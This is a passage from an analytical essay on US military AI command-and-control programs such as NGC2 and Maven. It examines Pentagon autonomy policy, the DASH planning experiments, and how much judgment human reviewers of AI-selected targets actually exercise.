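The goal also shrank. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. The head of CDAO had told Congress that his team was developing a joint data integration layer (Martell, 2024). By the time of GAO's audit, CDAO officials said there would be no single layer or repository for the whole department.

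Some remaining obstacles are legal and policy matters that no data fabric can remove. Rainmaker could hide a secret line from an ally, but someone with the authority still has to decide that the ally may read the rest. Officials told GAO that moving data between classification levels caused some of the longest delays. If Australia and Japan have no agreement to share data with each other, the United States also can't put both in the same network, even if it has agreements with each. The team coordinating CJADC2 told GAO that such problems were beyond its purview.

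### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army has made the most progress with its own systems. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data. Its four layers are communications links (transport), computers (infrastructure), data and applications. Anduril's prototype cost $99.6 million, according to Army Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*.

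The tests with the 4th Infantry Division began in September 2025 and gradually added more units. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reported that one exercise in early 2026 included jamming. In May the division used all four layers across two brigades, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. The largest test was in July, at a ten-day Project Convergence event in the Mojave Desert with about 10,000 participants and an opposing force.

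Afterward, the U.S. Army announced in *Army leaders* (2026) that NGC2 was "ready to scale." The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized." Officials also said that some of the hardware had trouble in the heat, according to Lawrence's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026).

The design follows the Army's side of the 2020 argument about the cloud. III Armored Corps, which began receiving the communications and computing layers in September 2026, is getting servers that can process data near the front as well as connect to a cloud. The Army has also kept Gallagher's emphasis on data. It now calls the data layer "the heart of NGC2," but it settled on a common version only in June 2026, three years after it had hoped to field Rainmaker. That month, even the Army's two test divisions were not yet synchronized, and the service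 aimed to synchronize them by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*.

I Corps, which oversees Army troops across the Indo-Pacific, is due to receive all four layers, starting with software in October 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, wanted the system throughout the corps by the end of fiscal year 2027 but said the pace depended on money. Ceder (2026) reported in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that the Army had awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion, and that Congress had not yet approved the Army's request for $904 million for 2027.

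NGC2 mainly links the Army's own forces. In October 2025, an Air Force program office became responsible for one of the main efforts to link every service's forces for joint attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cloud-Based Command and Control*.

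## What is left for humans to decide when the kill chain speeds up?

Brigadier General Coffman's pledge to keep a human in the loop at Yuma covered two different jobs. One was the gunner's in an armored truck, who could independently check FIRESTORM's target through the sights. "The human has to pull the trigger," Coffman told Breaking Defense.

The other job was confirming targets for the howitzer crews. Coffman didn't say what the person doing it would look at. Live video from a drone would put that person in almost as good a position as the gunner. If they saw only a labeled icon on the shared map, they would still be a human in the loop, but they would be approving the software's conclusion with no way to check it.

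### What Pentagon policy requires

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop. It sets no minimum level of judgment, so a minute spent studying drone video and a single click on an icon could both qualify.

The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. This is the main point of Freedberg's 2023 Breaking Defense article, *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the revised directive, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Freedberg that the revision made approval easier because program managers now knew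 which steps to follow.

Even specialists get the policy wrong. In a story about remarks by Murray, Breaking Defense once called a human role in the decision "official Defense Department policy." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected it and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

The directive mainly requires senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this "in cases of urgent military need." In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on specific weapons. Horowitz also said that the directive did not cover science and technology work, which Freedberg explained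 includes field experiments. Yuma therefore probably fell outside the review, and Coffman's pledge was the Army's own choice.

Some finished weapons are exempt too. Air-defense systems such as the Army's Patriot have an automatic mode for attacks with more missiles than a person can handle. The 2012 directive already exempted such defenses, and the 2023 version extended the exemption to networked weapons whose human supervisor is somewhere else. Freedberg reasoned that if the network failed, the supervisor could neither see what was happening nor give orders, but the weapon could still fire. That might save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but it might also get people killed if the weapon malfunctioned, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

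The review applies chiefly to weapons that can act on their own, so software that finds and ranks targets for a person to approve can avoid it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system. The technical difference between the two categories can also be small. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that only policy keeps some weapons from acting autonomously. Slew to cue was close to being such a weapon, since the software already aimed the gun and the gun fired electronically.

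On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary how the new version would guard against the risks of acting on AI targeting recommendations. The deadline fell in early September, but in late September Tan Jingjing (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the government had still not published a new version.

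Congress may put the existing phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observed. In September, the United States and Russia forced negotiators to drop a more specific rule, which would have required humans to review AI-selected targets, from a proposed United Nations framework, according to a Washington Post story summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

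### Choosing what the person sees

In Breaking Defense's *AIs vs. Uncertainty* (2021), Doug Matty, who directed the Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, said tests had shown that having a person in the loop "is not a huge time sink." He credited software that filtered the data before anyone saw it. He disagreed with the many people who worry that a country that keeps a human in the loop will lose to one that doesn't.

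The software first compares what different sensors report about a contact, a possible target, and may direct another sensor to look at it. Then it calculates how likely the contact is to be real. A radar return, a heat source and a picture of a tank, all from the same place, are better evidence than a picture alone, which might show an inflatable decoy.

The article gives no formula, but Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, shows how the calculation can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a contact being a tank start at 1 to 20, or just under 5%. Three sensors then report a tank, and each has a likelihood ratio of 5, which means that it reports a tank five times as often when one is there as when one isn't. If the sensors make their mistakes independently, the new odds are

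1/20 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6.25

Odds of 6.25 to 1 equal a probability of 6.25/7.25, or about 86%. The probability would have been 20% after one sensor and 56% after two. If the software shows people only contacts above 80%, this one appears after the third report.

If a heated decoy fools the infrared sensor every time it fools the camera, the infrared report adds nothing and the correct figure is 56%. Software that assumes the two sensors err independently will still display 86%.

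The filter also accounts for surprise. Information theorists measure the surprise of an event with probability *p* as log₂(1/*p*) bits. A coin landing heads carries one bit, and an event with probability 1/1,024 carries 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Breaking Defense calls these "bits of entropy," but entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes. The article's example is a possible sighting of enemy commandos just over the hill from headquarters, which deserves attention even if the evidence is weak.

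The more surprising an alert is, the less confidence it may warrant. If the chance that commandos are behind the hill starts at 1 in 1,024, three reports as strong as those in the tank example raise it only to about 11%. The alerts that most deserve a person's attention are therefore often false, and they also take the longest to check.

The main benefit Matty described is believable. He said the Army no longer had to "flood the individual user with a bunch of false detections" or send all of the video. Someone with five good contacts to examine will probably do better than someone with 500 bad ones. But that person judges only what the software has selected. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the National Defense University, argue that such ranking and narrowing "constrains independent human judgment." A reviewer can reject a false target on the screen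 but cannot consider an ambulance beside it if the software left the ambulance out.

Matty answered that machines already filter out most of their data. A missile-defense radar, for example, may screen out slow, low-flying objects because its designers built it to detect ballistic missiles. That is true, but a radar crew can learn such a rule, whereas it is harder to predict which contacts a machine-learning system will drop.

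The article also gives no times. Matty said that filtering "accelerated the mission," which presumably means that people worked faster with filtered data than with unfiltered data. To show that human approval adds little time, the Army would have to run the same system with and without it. A ten-second approval would hardly matter in a 20-minute call for fire but would take up half of a 20-second one.

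A year earlier, Freedberg had reported less encouraging results in Breaking Defense from experiments by the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Soldiers tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, which slowed their reactions. The two findings are compatible, because approving a target takes less work than steering a robot. But soldiers who don't trust a machine may want to do more than approve the targets it suggests.

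### The Air Force's planning experiments

The Air Force has published more numbers about people and AI than the Army did, though the Air Force's numbers concern planning. In 2025 its ABMS team ran three experiments called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies built AI tools to help military staff with tasks such as writing courses of action, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working without the tools.

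In the first, US and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI and then through a similar one with it. The Air Force said the tools made decisions seven times faster and that machine errors were "on par with human error," according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The story gives no error rate for the machines or the humans. Because the staff used AI only in the second scenario, practice may explain part of the improvement.

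In DASH-2, staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for attacking a set of targets, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked. Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and blamed them on programmers having had only two weeks. He did not say how many plans were bad or how often the human staff made mistakes.

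Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future." If an officer took one minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole job would take just over ten minutes, or 61 seconds per plan. With that check included, the AI would be about five times faster than the staff. The one-minute figure is hypothetical, but any realistic checking time would eliminate most of the 400-fold advantage.

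The AI did much better in DASH-3. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid," compared with 48% of those made by people, who took about 19 minutes. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and the story does not give the criteria or say whether the evaluators knew which plans came from a machine. It also compares the best of six companies' tools with the human participants as a group, and gives no scores for the other five.

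Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, added his own caveats. The Air Force had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Both people and tools received about 20 pages of briefing documents, whose contents the people often forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the documents so its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for real operations, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

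The AI's speed advantage also seems to have shrunk. Ohlund said the tools were "up to 90 percent faster." If that means 90% less time, a job that took people 19 minutes took the AI about two minutes, compared with eight seconds in DASH-2.

In DASH-3, people's own plans failed more than half the time, compared with 3% of the machine's plans. Human reviewers may therefore not be good at spotting the machine plans that fail. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, so they might still catch the failures, but the published results do not include a test of whether they can.

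### Maven in the Iran war

The problem arose in combat during the 2026 war with Iran. The United States used the Maven Smart System, which the Army had tried out at Yuma, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that this was ten times what had been possible before Maven.

Maven puts many steps of the kill chain into one program, built mainly by the software company Palantir. AI models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. People are supposed to review the AI's labels. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but gives no accuracy figures to support this.

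Such software could give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. A commander could use the hours saved to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets. The tenfold increase suggests that much of the time saved in Iran went to attacking more targets.

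Just before the Yuma demonstrations, Klare (2020) warned in *The Pentagon's Next Project* that commanders short of time "may simply find themselves endorsing decisions made by machines." Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reported that critics made the same complaint about Iran, saying human oversight was becoming a "rubber stamp." The article also cited researchers' concern that people who leave the analysis to software for long enough get worse at catching its mistakes.

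According to Tech Brew, military tests as of 2024 found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against about 84% for human analysts. The tests measured object recognition, such as telling a truck from a tree, before any human review, and the software has probably improved since. The 60% figure therefore doesn't mean that 400 of the 1,000 targets were wrong. But when a system makes many mistakes, a great deal depends on the people who check its work.

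Tech Brew also says that AI apparently let about 20 people do targeting work in Iran that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS traces the comparison to Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show how many people reviewed targets in Iran.

Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that military leaders have repeatedly said people still make the final decision to strike. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, distinguished between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. Coffman, by then also retired, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were trying to replace humans with AI and that the United States was not. He had held the same position in 2020, but it doesn't answer the critics, who accept that a person approves each strike but doubt that the approval involves much judgment.

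Anthropic, whose Claude model has powered Maven's language functions, set a limit much like Coffman's. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's limit does allow Claude to help people choose targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

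It is not known how carefully people reviewed the targets in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages one target every 173 seconds, or one every 86 seconds for the 1,000 targets on the first day. These averages don't show how long each review took, because many people can work at once and planners may have approved some targets long before the war. If 20 people had each worked a 12-hour shift to review the first day's targets that same day, each target would have received about 14 minutes of one person's attention. With 200 people, it would have received more than two hours.

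None of these accounts reports how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target, what evidence they saw or how often they rejected a target. A reviewer who rejects nothing may be careless or may have excellent software, so the rejection rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the approved targets turned out to be wrong.
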